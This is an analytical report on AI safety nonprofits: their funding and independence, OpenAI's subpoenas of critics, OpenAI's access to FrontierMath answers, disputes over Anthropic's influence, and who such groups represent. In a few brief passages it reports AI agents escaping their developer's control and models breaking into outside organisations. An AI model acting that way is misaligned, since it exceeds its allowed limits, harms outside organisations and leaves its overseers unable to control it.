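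Companies also go to court. Musk's AI company has challenged a Californian law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that it violates free speech. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that an appeals court ruling could also endanger other transparency laws. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, organised a brief from many groups defending the law. The size of that coalition is better evidence that advocacy groups care about the subject than that consumers do, although 01net's *Legal Nonprofit LASST and Broad Coalition Defend the Public’s Right to Know* presents it as evidence of consumer concern.

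### OpenAI's subpoenas

Advocates who criticise a large company may have to pay for lawyers. In 2025, as part of its defence against Elon Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. They included Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project, a very small group that monitors AI companies.

A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to Nathan Calvin at his home one evening in August, while Encode was campaigning for SB 53. Calvin said OpenAI demanded his private messages about the bill with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He accused the company of using Musk's lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics, and said Musk had nothing to do with Encode. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted to know about every journalist, congressional office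 and former employee his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had filed a brief in support of Musk's case, and that companies routinely ask for documents from outsiders who involve themselves in a lawsuit. He said several groups had opposed the restructuring soon after Musk did, and OpenAI wanted to know who was paying them. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only asked that it fit with other rules.

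OpenAI had some reason to ask about funding. Musk had given money to the Future of Life Institute years earlier, and it would be relevant to the case if a rival had secretly paid for a campaign. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI needed Encode's messages about a state bill, which is the most convincing part of Calvin's complaint. Even OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

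The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, and they brought Encode and the Midas Project more attention than either had ever had. But Johnston said insurers later refused to cover his group because of the dispute, which could close a small nonprofit more effectively than a court could. Some other groups may have decided to keep quiet about OpenAI, but nobody knows how many.

### Whether an advocate can still be a neutral expert

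Nonprofits that measure or test AI have another reason to hesitate, because they might lose their reputation for neutrality if they take sides. Research on scientists suggests that the risk depends on what they advocate. In an experiment published in 2017, John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans a post by an invented climate scientist. Participants found him about as credible when he called for action on climate change as when he only described the evidence. His credibility fell only when he recommended building more nuclear power stations.

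Supporting a candidate seems riskier. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. In a later experiment with 4,260 Americans, Floyd Zhang told some of them about the endorsement. Trump supporters who were told trusted *Nature* much less and were less willing to read its articles on Covid-19, while Biden supporters' trust hardly changed. A charity's founders can lawfully run a c4 or super PAC that supports candidates, but a voter who dislikes its adverts may blame the charity too.

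Neither experiment was about AI or nonprofits, and both measured what ordinary readers thought. A legislator's aide who has worked with an institute for years will judge it on more than one post or endorsement. Experts who stay out of politics also leave legislators to rely on company lobbyists for technical advice. The drafters of SB 1047 and SB 53 had to define which models each bill covered, and a wrong definition could have made either bill useless.

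A more serious danger is that advocacy changes the research itself. Suppose an institute has spent a year telling legislators that AI is improving dangerously fast, and its new data show a slowdown a week before the vote. Its staff will be tempted to check the data once more and publish after the vote. An institute that wants both roles can reduce the temptation by fixing its publication dates in advance and having people who don't work on its campaigns interpret the data. Otherwise it can leave the campaigning to another organisation and publish figures that both sides can use.

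## Independence from funders and AI companies

An organisation is independent of a funder or a company if it could publish something that seriously hurt them and still carry on its work. Honest staff are not enough to make it independent, because they may know that one blunt report would lose them their main grant or their access to a developer's models. An independent group can still be wrong, so independence is only one reason to believe its findings.

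### Five tests

The easiest way to check an organisation's independence is to see how much of its income comes from one source. Suppose an institute spends $5 million a year, $4 million of it from one foundation, and has savings of $6 million. If it offends the foundation and loses the grant, it can carry on unchanged for a year and a half while it looks for other funding. With savings of $500,000, it would have about six weeks. Several donors are safer than one only if they decide separately, because five foundations that listen to the same adviser may all withdraw in the same month.

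For an organisation that tests models, it matters just as much whether a company can withdraw access to them. Even governments face this problem. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had not received Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The British government replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic.

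Another test is who controls publication. A funder that can delete a paragraph, or delay publication until after a product launch, has some power over the findings even if it never uses that power.

Staff can also have personal ties to AI companies. An employee who owns shares in a developer loses money if her criticism succeeds, and one who hopes to work there has a reason to soften her criticism. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* notes that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Public bodies have the same problem. Matt Clifford said he would step down as chair of ARIA, a British public research funder, after critics objected to his new full-time job at Anthropic.

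The last test is whether the organisation discloses its ties, since outsiders can't apply the other four tests without this information. METR has stated that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, praises this candour but thinks METR would probably have to step aside if it had to meet the legal standard for accountants, who may not audit people they have lived with or dated. The comparison is fair but limited, because accountants take fees from the companies they audit and METR does not.

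### Who pays for the work

A few sources provide most of the money. The figures below mix grants, plans and pledges, and some cover causes other than AI. The percentages are shares of the $1.85 billion in Manifund's digest for 2026.

| Funder | Source of the money | Recent figures |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna | $1 billion allocated to catastrophic risks, about 54% of the total expected for 2026 |
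| OpenAI Foundation | Shares in OpenAI | About $41 million for all causes in 2025; $250 million expected for AI resilience in 2026, about 14% of the total |
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | Shares in Anthropic | A pledge worth $112 billion, for all causes |
| Anthropic | Company money and shares | $40 million in 2026 for one advocacy group; 5% of its shares for a new Public Benefit Fund |
| General foundations, such as Packard and Pew | Fortunes older than the AI industry | Part of the $71 million that METR raised in six months of 2026 |

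Even if all of the OpenAI Foundation's grants in 2025 had gone to AI safety, they would have equalled only 7 per cent of that year's total of $566 million. Governments pay for their own bodies, such as the AI Security Institute, and award some research grants.

*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report published by KSL in November 2026, covers the founders' pledge and the company's fund. It also mentions an estimate that staff and founders of the leading American AI companies might intend to give at least $37 billion a year to charity. Little of this money has arrived yet because many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

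Coefficient Giving is also connected to Anthropic through Moskovitz, who was an early investor. He and Tuna moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites Forbes estimates that the stake was worth $500 million in November 2025 and could be as much as 0.8 per cent of the company. At Anthropic's November 2026 valuation of $1.5 trillion, 0.8 per cent would be worth $12 billion, more than the $10.1 billion in assets that the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, reported in its latest available tax filing. If the upper estimate is right, the couple's future giving may depend heavily on Anthropic's share price.

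This kind of conflict can also work against the company under examination. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), Redwood Research, which helped to investigate OpenAI's agents, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's founders invested in Anthropic, so their organisation is supporting a group that examines Anthropic's main rival. There is no sign that this affected Redwood's findings, but OpenAI could bring it up if it disliked a report.

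### A mathematics test that OpenAI owned

Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark shows how a nonprofit with other sources of income can still give a company too much control. Epoch describes the arrangement in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It approached several possible funders before OpenAI commissioned 300 advanced problems. OpenAI owned the problems and could see both the questions and the answers. Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement.

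Epoch asked OpenAI for permission to disclose the company's funding before it announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, but did not get it until December, shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model. Epoch disclosed the funding on 20 December. The same day, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored just over 25 per cent on the benchmark, which OpenAI had paid for and whose answers it could read. Earlier models had scored less than 2 per cent.

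More than 60 mathematicians had helped to write the problems. According to an Epoch contractor's complaint, relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, they had not known about OpenAI's role, and most had assumed that only Epoch would use their work. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and explained that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure (Fortune, 2025), but Epoch later acknowledged that the contract had never stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying.

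| | At the launch in November 2024 | After the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Does the public know who paid? | No | Yes, and Epoch promises to disclose future sponsors |
| Do contributors know? | Many did not | Epoch promises to tell them before they take part |
| Can OpenAI see the answers? | Yes | Yes, except for 50 problems |
| Who owns the problems? | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Can Epoch publish any model's results? | Yes | Yes |

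The 50 hidden answers give Epoch a way to check OpenAI's scores. If a company had trained its model on the answers it could see, the model should do worse on the 50 problems with hidden answers. But a set this small can reveal only a large difference. If a model can solve 25 per cent of such problems, its score on 50 of them has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so it could easily score anywhere from 13 to 37 per cent by chance. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but wrote that Epoch couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on the hidden set.

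Epoch would have passed the income test, since it was "primarily funded by Open Philanthropy" at the time and could probably have survived without OpenAI. But for one project, it had signed away control over what it could disclose. Epoch has since shown some independence by publicly correcting faulty problems in the same benchmark. Other researchers still cannot look for errors freely, because Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems.

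### Whether Anthropic's leaders fund the whole field

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories write that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuse it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also object that the company weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for rules that suited it.

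At least 80 prominent people had signed the petition by the first day, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), and more than 1,000 did so later. They included people who disagree with each other in most other arguments about AI. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Some signatories run technology companies, and one co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI, so not all of them are disinterested.

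The Center for AI Safety claimed in its newsletter (*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*) that Anthropic's leadership "built most of the AI safety ecosystem and is roughly its sole funder". It argued that this discourages researchers from criticising the company, because they fear losing future grants or jobs.

CAIS's claim about funding is wrong as a description of grants in 2025 and 2026. Moskovitz and Tuna, whose money supports the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, are investors in Anthropic but do not lead it. The OpenAI Foundation and older foundations also pay for part of the work. Coefficient Giving's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. That is a good reason to disclose a tie, but not to count Coefficient Giving's money as coming from Anthropic's leaders. Anthropic's leaders also can't have built most of the field through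 their company, because it dates from 2021, when MIRI was already two decades old.

The claim is more plausible as a forecast. If the co-founders gave a tenth of their $112 billion pledge to AI safety over ten years, they would give $1.12 billion a year. If all other funding stayed at the level expected for 2026, that would be about 38 per cent of the total, and more than Coefficient Giving would provide. The combined share linked to Anthropic would be higher still if its employees or its new fund also gave to AI safety.

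Fear of losing future grants could silence even people who have not yet received any money, so the grant data do not show whether the field holds back criticism. Several organisations clearly do speak out. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, signed the statement. In October Nathan Calvin of Encode published a long list of complaints about Anthropic, including its abandoned commitment to pause and a leaked draft bill that would have overridden many state laws. Calvin risked losing a useful ally, since Encode and Anthropic had supported the same Californian law a year earlier.

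Dario Amodei answered him at length, according to Zvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei listed decisions that had disadvantaged Anthropic, such as delaying its Mythos model and supporting limits on chip exports. Zvi welcomed the exchange but did not accept everything Amodei wrote.

These examples show that criticism is possible, but they come from people who were willing to speak. The best-known signatories of the statement are professors and company founders who don't need grants for AI safety. This could be because people who do need them are keeping quiet, or because CAIS simply wanted famous names. One could anonymously survey researchers at nonprofits about whether they had ever withheld criticism of a company, and why. One could also compare how the same groups responded when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations that summer. If groups with ties to Anthropic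 were consistently gentler about its break-ins, after allowing for differences in severity, that would support CAIS's view.

### Two opposite charges

Some officials and people in the industry think donors and companies manufacture concern about AI. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025) disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judging Clark and Amodei sincere. In September 2026 President Trump went further than Sacks and called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026).

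In a post viewed nearly five million times, the blogger Bass (2026) argued that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". He said that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares had grown to more than $7.7 billion, and that the same money supports both METR and the Tarbell Center, which promotes journalism about AI. In his account, alarming articles make Anthropic look powerful and METR look necessary. As Anthropic's value rises, he argued, donors have more to spend on METR and the Tarbell Center.

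The last step of Bass's argument is false if METR follows its rule against taking money from the companies it evaluates or their employees. The $7.7 billion figure also assumes the highest Forbes estimate of Moskovitz's stake. And alarm may not raise the value of Anthropic's shares, since the nonprofits that want a court to freeze its development quote its executives' warnings as evidence. Bass's point about concentration is stronger, because when a few donors pay for much of a field, its organisations have a common interest in keeping those donors worried.

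Critics who say donors manufacture concern would need evidence that donors reward alarming results and punish reassuring ones. Emails showing this would be the best proof, but a pattern of cancelled grants would also be persuasive. Most of the public evidence suggests otherwise. MIRI was worried about advanced AI long before Anthropic existed, and METR lowered its estimates of recent models' abilities when it found a mistake.

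More plausibly, donors amplify some concerns over others. Campos and Schiff note that some of the dangers may appear only in the future, so the field gets little feedback on which strategies work. A charity that distributes mosquito nets can count malaria cases, but donors to AI safety have no such measure and must rely more on their own beliefs.

Other critics think safety groups serve the AI companies. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction is more comfortable for Silicon Valley than talk of surveillance or military AI. In a debate that Albergotti quotes, the commentator Liron Shapira argued that because Anthropic is known for caution, its work makes building dangerous AI look acceptable. Nonprofits that praise Anthropic as the most responsible developer may add to this effect even if they receive no money from the company.

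Direct payments are a more obvious concern. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the policy arm of the Public First network, and Amodei personally gave $1 million to a linked super PAC, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*. Public First Action may sincerely want the rules it asks for, but it would struggle to survive a public quarrel with Anthropic.

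This charge would gain support if groups accepted a company's bill that they would have rejected from anyone else, or never asked for anything that would cost their donors money. One recent case counts against it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has links to the same network, campaigned in 2026 against a federal bill because it would override state laws, as Anthropic's leaked draft would also have done. An evaluator's record can be harder to interpret. In October METR questioned the methods behind an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low, and either an honest or a timid evaluator might have written that.

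Grant records could help test both charges. A long halt to AI development would probably lower the value of Anthropic's shares, so donors who hold them would lose money if campaigners for a halt succeeded. Both charges look unconvincing if those donors fund such campaigners anyway, but deserve more attention if they fund only evaluators and groups that want rules Anthropic can easily meet.

### What more independence would cost

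Having more donors protects an organisation against losing any one of them. A nonprofit director told the Associated Press that effective altruists have already learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. The same article recalled Sam Bankman-Fried, a major backer of the movement who went to prison for fraud. But twenty small donors take up more time than one large donor, because they want more meetings and reports. The protection may also be weaker than it looks, since twenty donors who work at Anthropic would all have less to give if the company's shares fell.

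New donors also need groups to give to. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that only a handful of advocacy groups in Washington are ready to receive gifts from newly rich AI employees, and that most of these groups follow the same political strategy. He wants donors to help found groups with other strategies. Leicht liked the federal bill that the existing groups rejected, so he isn't neutral, but his point that donors have few options doesn't depend on his view of the bill. New groups would take time to find credible staff, and they might weaken the field by contradicting each other in front of legislators.

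An endowment gives an organisation the most freedom, because nobody can take it back after an unwelcome report. But an institute that spends $20 million a year and draws 4 per cent a year from its endowment needs $500 million, enough to run 25 such institutes for a year. Locking up that much money would be a mistake if the greatest danger comes within the next few years. Donors also lose a way to correct an endowed institute that starts doing poor work. A reserve of three years' spending would cost $60 million and would give the institute time to replace a donor it had offended. With either fund, the institute should sell any shares it receives in AI companies, so that its income does not depend on the companies it examines.

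Public money depends on politicians rather than on the price of AI shares. An American institute that relied on federal grants would have reason to worry when the president calls its subject a hoax. Grants from an independent agency, fixed for several years, would reduce this danger, but they tend to arrive slowly. The agency's leaders may also have ties to AI companies, as Clifford's resignation showed.

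Disclosure is the easiest remedy. The Associated Press report on Anthropic's expected donations ends with a two-sentence disclosure naming the foundation that supports AP's coverage of philanthropy. An AI nonprofit could name its funders in every report, along with who gave it access and who could remove text. Some donors might stop giving if they had to be named, particularly after OpenAI sent subpoenas to its critics. Disclosure also doesn't remove the conflict, so it is enough for a small tie but not for a sponsor who owns the test.

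Refusing company money removes the most direct pressure, but some work will then be smaller or never happen. Epoch had looked for other funding before it accepted OpenAI's offer, so FrontierMath might not have existed in the same form without that money.

A rule against taking money from AI companies will become harder to write in spring 2027, when many Anthropic employees can sell their shares. Some will leave the company before they give, and others will give through donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors recommend gifts to charities. A nonprofit has to decide whether its ban covers gifts from former employees, from these accounts and from foundations that hold shares in AI companies. A strict ban would shut it out of what may become the field's largest source of money. A nonprofit that evaluates Anthropic has a much better reason to accept that loss than one that trains new researchers.

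## Whom nonprofits speak for

A nonprofit can be independent of every funder and company and still speak only for its own staff. Voters did not choose the people who run METR or PauseAI and cannot dismiss them. Yet advocates often claim to speak for the public, workers or future generations.

Aid charities faced this problem long before AI groups did. In 2000, after protesters had shut down trade talks in Seattle, *The Economist* asked, "Who elected Oxfam?" Montanaro's book *Who Elected Oxfam?* summarises the magazine's complaint that activists claimed to act for the world's poor, but some of their demands, such as higher labour standards, might drive factories out of poor countries. The magazine also objected that activists, unlike Western governments, did not have to answer to voters.

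### Four reasons to listen

A legislator may have good reason to listen to a group that the public didn't elect. Its members may have consented to what it says and be able to vote its leaders out. Its staff may have expertise that legislators lack. Some of the people in it may have experienced the harm under discussion, such as losing benefits because of a faulty algorithm. Or it may have a good argument, which anyone can check without knowing who made it.

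These grounds apply very differently to a trade union, a technical institute and a group that speaks for future generations.

| Ground | Writers' union | Technical institute | Group for future generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' consent | Strong: members elect leaders and vote on contracts | None | Impossible to obtain |
| Expertise | Good on how studios use AI, weak on what the next model could do | Good on what models can do, no special authority on which risks to accept | Varies, and nobody knows what people will want in 2126 |
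| Experience of harm | Strong | Usually weak | None |
| Argument | Useful, especially with outsiders | Useful for explaining what its data mean | Its main ground |

The Writers Guild of America, a union of film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023. It won a contract under which studios cannot force writers to use AI and must tell them when material they receive is AI-generated. Members approved the contract by 8,435 votes to 90, so the union had excellent evidence that writers wanted it. But the vote did not measure what viewers wanted, and a union could win a rule that helped its members but harmed everyone else.

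METR has no members, but this did not matter for its report on the Hugging Face attack, because readers only needed to know whether the findings were right. Its expertise counts for much less in deciding how much danger the public should accept in return for better medicines.

People born in 2100 cannot join a nonprofit that claims to speak for them today, or object to what it says. They would presumably want humanity to survive, so a nonprofit can speak for that interest with some confidence. It is much harder to say whether they would want slower AI development if it also delayed a cure for cancer. Two groups could demand opposite policies on their behalf, and nobody could ask them which they prefer. An elected body can give a representative of future people some authority, as Wales did with a 2015 law that created a commissioner for future generations. A nonprofit without such a mandate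 has to rely on its arguments.

### Representatives or holders of power

Montanaro calls people "self-appointed representatives" if they claim to speak for others and decision-makers accept them in that role. Martin Luther King was one, and so is the musician Bono when he asks world leaders to cancel African debt. Montanaro thinks such people can improve democracy, because elections underrepresent some groups and exclude people in other countries. For example, a Kenyan content moderator has no vote in California, where many of the companies that decide her working conditions are based.

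Montanaro proposes looking for ways other than elections for people to authorise a representative and hold them to account. The Kenyan moderator might be able to join the group, correct its statements or publicly disown it. She warns that if we don't treat such groups as representatives, they may feel obliged mainly to their donors.

*The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation* (Rubenstein, 2014) argues that representation is usually the wrong standard for judging international charities. Most of them deny that they represent anyone, and in one survey fewer than 10 per cent claimed to speak for poorer countries or their organisations. But they sometimes have power like a government's, and Rubenstein would judge them mainly by whether they misuse it.

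One of Rubenstein's examples is a 2010 American law that required companies to show that minerals in their products had not contributed to the conflict in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Two campaigning organisations, Enough and Global Witness, helped to write the provision. Academics and activists in both countries warned that mining companies would leave Congo rather than comply, and that tens of thousands of miners would lose their jobs. Rubenstein says this seems largely to have happened, though Enough disagrees. One critic complained that members of Congress had let Enough choose most of the witnesses at hearings, so they heard little from opponents.

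In 2011, Oxfam and three Ghanaian organisations reported that Ghana's health insurance scheme might cover as little as 18 per cent of the population, while official figures implied 62 per cent. The insurance authority accused Oxfam of trying to "tarnish a home grown African initiative", but later changed its method and arrived at a much lower figure. Rubenstein considers Oxfam's conduct more democratic and just than the Congo campaigners'. One likely reason is that Ghana's government could check the claim and was free to reject the advice, whereas Congolese miners could not reject an American law.

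By this standard, it matters little that Californians never elected Encode, which sponsored the state's two bills on frontier AI. The companies that would have borne the costs had ample opportunity to object, and the governor vetoed one of the bills. A Washington nonprofit that helped write AI rules for Kenyan companies without hearing from any of them would be much closer to the Congo case.

Both tests are useful, but for different claims. A group that says "artists want this" should be able to show that artists agree. An institute that claims to speak for nobody can still misuse its power, for example by exaggerating a finding just before a vote.

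### Who gets into the room

Groups focused on extreme risk began with an unusually narrow set of people. Campos and Schiff attribute this partly to the groups' early decision to treat AI risk as a technical problem. If the solution is better computer science, most people have nothing to contribute. The climate and animal welfare movements presented their causes as social problems from the start, so anyone could help by changing their diet, joining a protest or pressuring a company. When Campos and Schiff were writing, around 2024, the largest AI safety protest movement was still very small and consisted overwhelmingly of experts.

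Campaigns such as Team Human have since reached a far larger audience, but people who sign a petition because a YouTuber recommended it have not helped choose its demands.

Narrow participation has also been a problem at official meetings. Just before the Bletchley summit in November 2023, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions and rights groups, called it a "missed opportunity" in an open letter to the British prime minister. They complained that it excluded the workers and communities most affected by AI and focused on remote dangers.

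The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, was meant to be more inclusive. In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions of civil society groups welcomed the meeting but found that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented and that participants from outside government had few chances to speak directly with governments. The coalitions want the UN to help people from poorer countries obtain visas, hold regional and online consultations before the next meeting, and announce changes to panels at least two weeks ahead. Last-minute invitations are hard to accept for people who need a visa and a grant to attend.

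This is the participants' own account and includes no attendance figures. The UN could make the complaint easier to check by publishing how many people from each region and type of organisation applied, attended and spoke.

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) drew on researchers in 135 countries, who answered up to 382 questions each using public evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. They found a national AI policy or something similar in 73 countries. Governments consulted civil society groups while drafting 37 of these policies, and only 25 of the policies provided for groups to take part or monitor the policy afterwards. The report's summary counts 36 countries with a working way for civil society to participate in AI governance, such as seats on an advisory body, but its main text counts 40.

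Adams and colleagues do not divide these counts between richer and poorer countries, but they score each country's civil society engagement from 0 to 100. The scores average about 30 for the 32 European countries and 9 for the 39 African ones. Most of the score depends on how many AI projects civil society groups ran and how many subjects they covered, so it partly reflects whether the groups can afford staff. However, some richer countries score lower than poorer ones, as Singapore does with 3 to South Africa's 44.

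### Extreme risks and present harms

People who worry about AI have also tried to exclude each other from the debate. Google pushed Timnit Gebru, a leading AI ethics researcher, to resign in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the problems of large language models. When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology, left Google in 2023 to warn about extreme risks, several of Gebru's supporters asked why he had not spoken up for her.

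Gebru had already founded the Distributed AI Research Institute and wanted to start a "Slow AI" movement. Yet when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause, she and other ethics researchers criticised its emphasis on extinction. Campos and Schiff point out that the two groups would seem to be more natural allies of each other than of the AI industry.

The case for putting present harms first is that we know who the victims are and often what would help them, but governments still don't act. The Global Index found credible evidence that 35 of 135 governments had used AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks, including mass biometric surveillance and discriminatory public services. Only 39 countries had any policy to protect workers from AI's effects, and only 18 per cent required the government to disclose its algorithms. Solving today's problems may also be the best preparation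 for later ones, because a regulator that can't check a benefits algorithm is unlikely to control a superintelligent AI.

The best argument for putting extreme risks first is that societies usually learn from their mistakes, but nobody could learn from human extinction. Poor people who have no influence over the AI race would die with everyone else. Fixing a biased hiring tool is worthwhile, but it would not help prevent AI agents from escaping their developer's control, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. On this view, a small chance of extinction deserves far more attention than it gets, even if today's harms are certain.

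The disagreement is partly about how likely a catastrophe is, and partly about whether the same laws and institutions would help with both problems. Campos and Schiff suggest separating several choices that people tend to combine: which AI capabilities to study, whether to focus on current or future effects, how much uncertainty to accept, and whether to concentrate on the worst outcomes. Calling one camp "long-term" and the other "short-term" hides the fact that an engineered pandemic could be both extreme and close, while AI might take decades to weaken trade unions.

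The camps have cooperated best when one demand served both. The campaign against a federal ban on state AI laws brought together people who wanted to protect children and people who feared catastrophe, because the ban threatened laws addressing either concern. The 2026 lawsuit to freeze frontier AI also brought consumer and child-safety groups together with the Alliance for Secure AI.

Civil society coalitions and scientists also share some red lines. The coalitions at the UN dialogue asked for bans or moratoriums on mass biometric surveillance, harmful social scoring and AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats significantly worse. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 also wanted to stop AI from helping people build weapons of mass destruction. Only the scientists' list included AI that copies or improves itself without human involvement.

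The safety and ethics camps are still divided by competition for some of the same grants. They also disagree about AI developers, whom many safety researchers work with or hope to join and many ethics researchers regard as the main problem. A federal bill that set strict rules for frontier models but cancelled state laws on hiring algorithms would probably split the camps again. Groups that fear extinction might accept that exchange, but job applicants rejected by an algorithm would lose a right that the state laws had given them.

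### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly avoids some of these quarrels over who represents the public by choosing ordinary people at random. The organisers might send letters to 10,000 households and get 400 volunteers. They then draw 100 of the volunteers by lot so that the group matches the population on age, sex, region and education. If 60 per cent of the volunteers have degrees but only 35 per cent of the population does, the assembly gets 35 graduates. The assembly can still be unrepresentative, because people who give up several weekends to discuss AI probably care about it more than their neighbours do. Organisers can reduce this problem by paying members and also matching them to the population on their opinions of AI.

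The assembly's members first hear from experts and advocates on different sides and question them. They then talk in small groups, where a trained facilitator keeps the most confident person from doing all the talking. Finally, they draft recommendations and vote on them, and the organisers publish the results. Unlike a poll, the assembly shows what people think after they have had time to learn about the subject.

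Online methods are cheaper and can include more people, but they usually involve less discussion. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to influence technology, asked about 1,000 Americans which rules a chatbot should follow. The sample roughly matched the adult population in age, sex, income and region, but excluded people who knew little about generative AI.

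Participants used Polis, a website on which people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis does not let people reply to each other, which prevents insults but also means they cannot ask each other for reasons. The software groups people who vote alike and finds statements that every group supports. Participants broadly agreed that a chatbot should be impartial and accessible to people with disabilities. They split over whether it should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, so the organisers left that out.

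The researchers turned the popular statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own list. They trained one small model on each list. The two did about equally well at language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's list showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes.

Anthropic acted on the results only to a limited extent. In March 2024 it announced that it had added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution of its Claude 3 models, and it credited the exercise for the addition. It had not promised to adopt the public's list, and it otherwise kept its own.

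### When consultation is decoration

Critics of public consultations suspect that companies and governments use them to make settled decisions look democratic. A consultation held for that reason can do harm, because officials can answer later objections by pointing out that the public took part.

The Anthropic exercise gives critics some support. The company asked people how a chatbot should behave, but not whether it should build more powerful models. Its researchers and their partner also wrote the opening statements, decided which contributions to remove and turned the rest into principles. However, about half of the ideas on the public's list differed from the company's, and at least one of these affected a product that millions of people used.

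Assemblies have had much more influence when a public body agreed in advance to consider their recommendations. Ireland's parliament asked a Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly chosen members and a judge to examine the country's constitutional ban on abortion. In 2017 the assembly recommended a liberal law, and the following year 66 per cent of voters chose to remove the ban. The politicians didn't have to follow the assembly, but they had agreed to consider its report and could let the electorate decide.

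A government's promise to act on a citizens' assembly's proposals may not be enough. President Macron told the 150 members of France's climate convention that he would pass on their proposals "without filter". He immediately rejected three of the 149, and his government weakened many others. The members met again in 2021 to grade the government's response and gave it 3.3 out of 10. The grade made it harder for the government to claim that it had done what they asked, though it didn't restore their proposals.

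Nonprofits invited to a consultation can ask whether the decision is still open, who wrote the question, and whether the host will answer each recommendation in writing. If the answers are poor, a small group may do better to spend its time on a court case or a campaign.

Nonprofits can also consult the public just for show. A group that wants to ban superintelligence could pay for a citizens' assembly, choose alarming speakers and present the result as public opinion. The result would be more convincing if the group let opponents choose half the speakers and promised beforehand to publish the recommendations, even if the members voted to let development continue.
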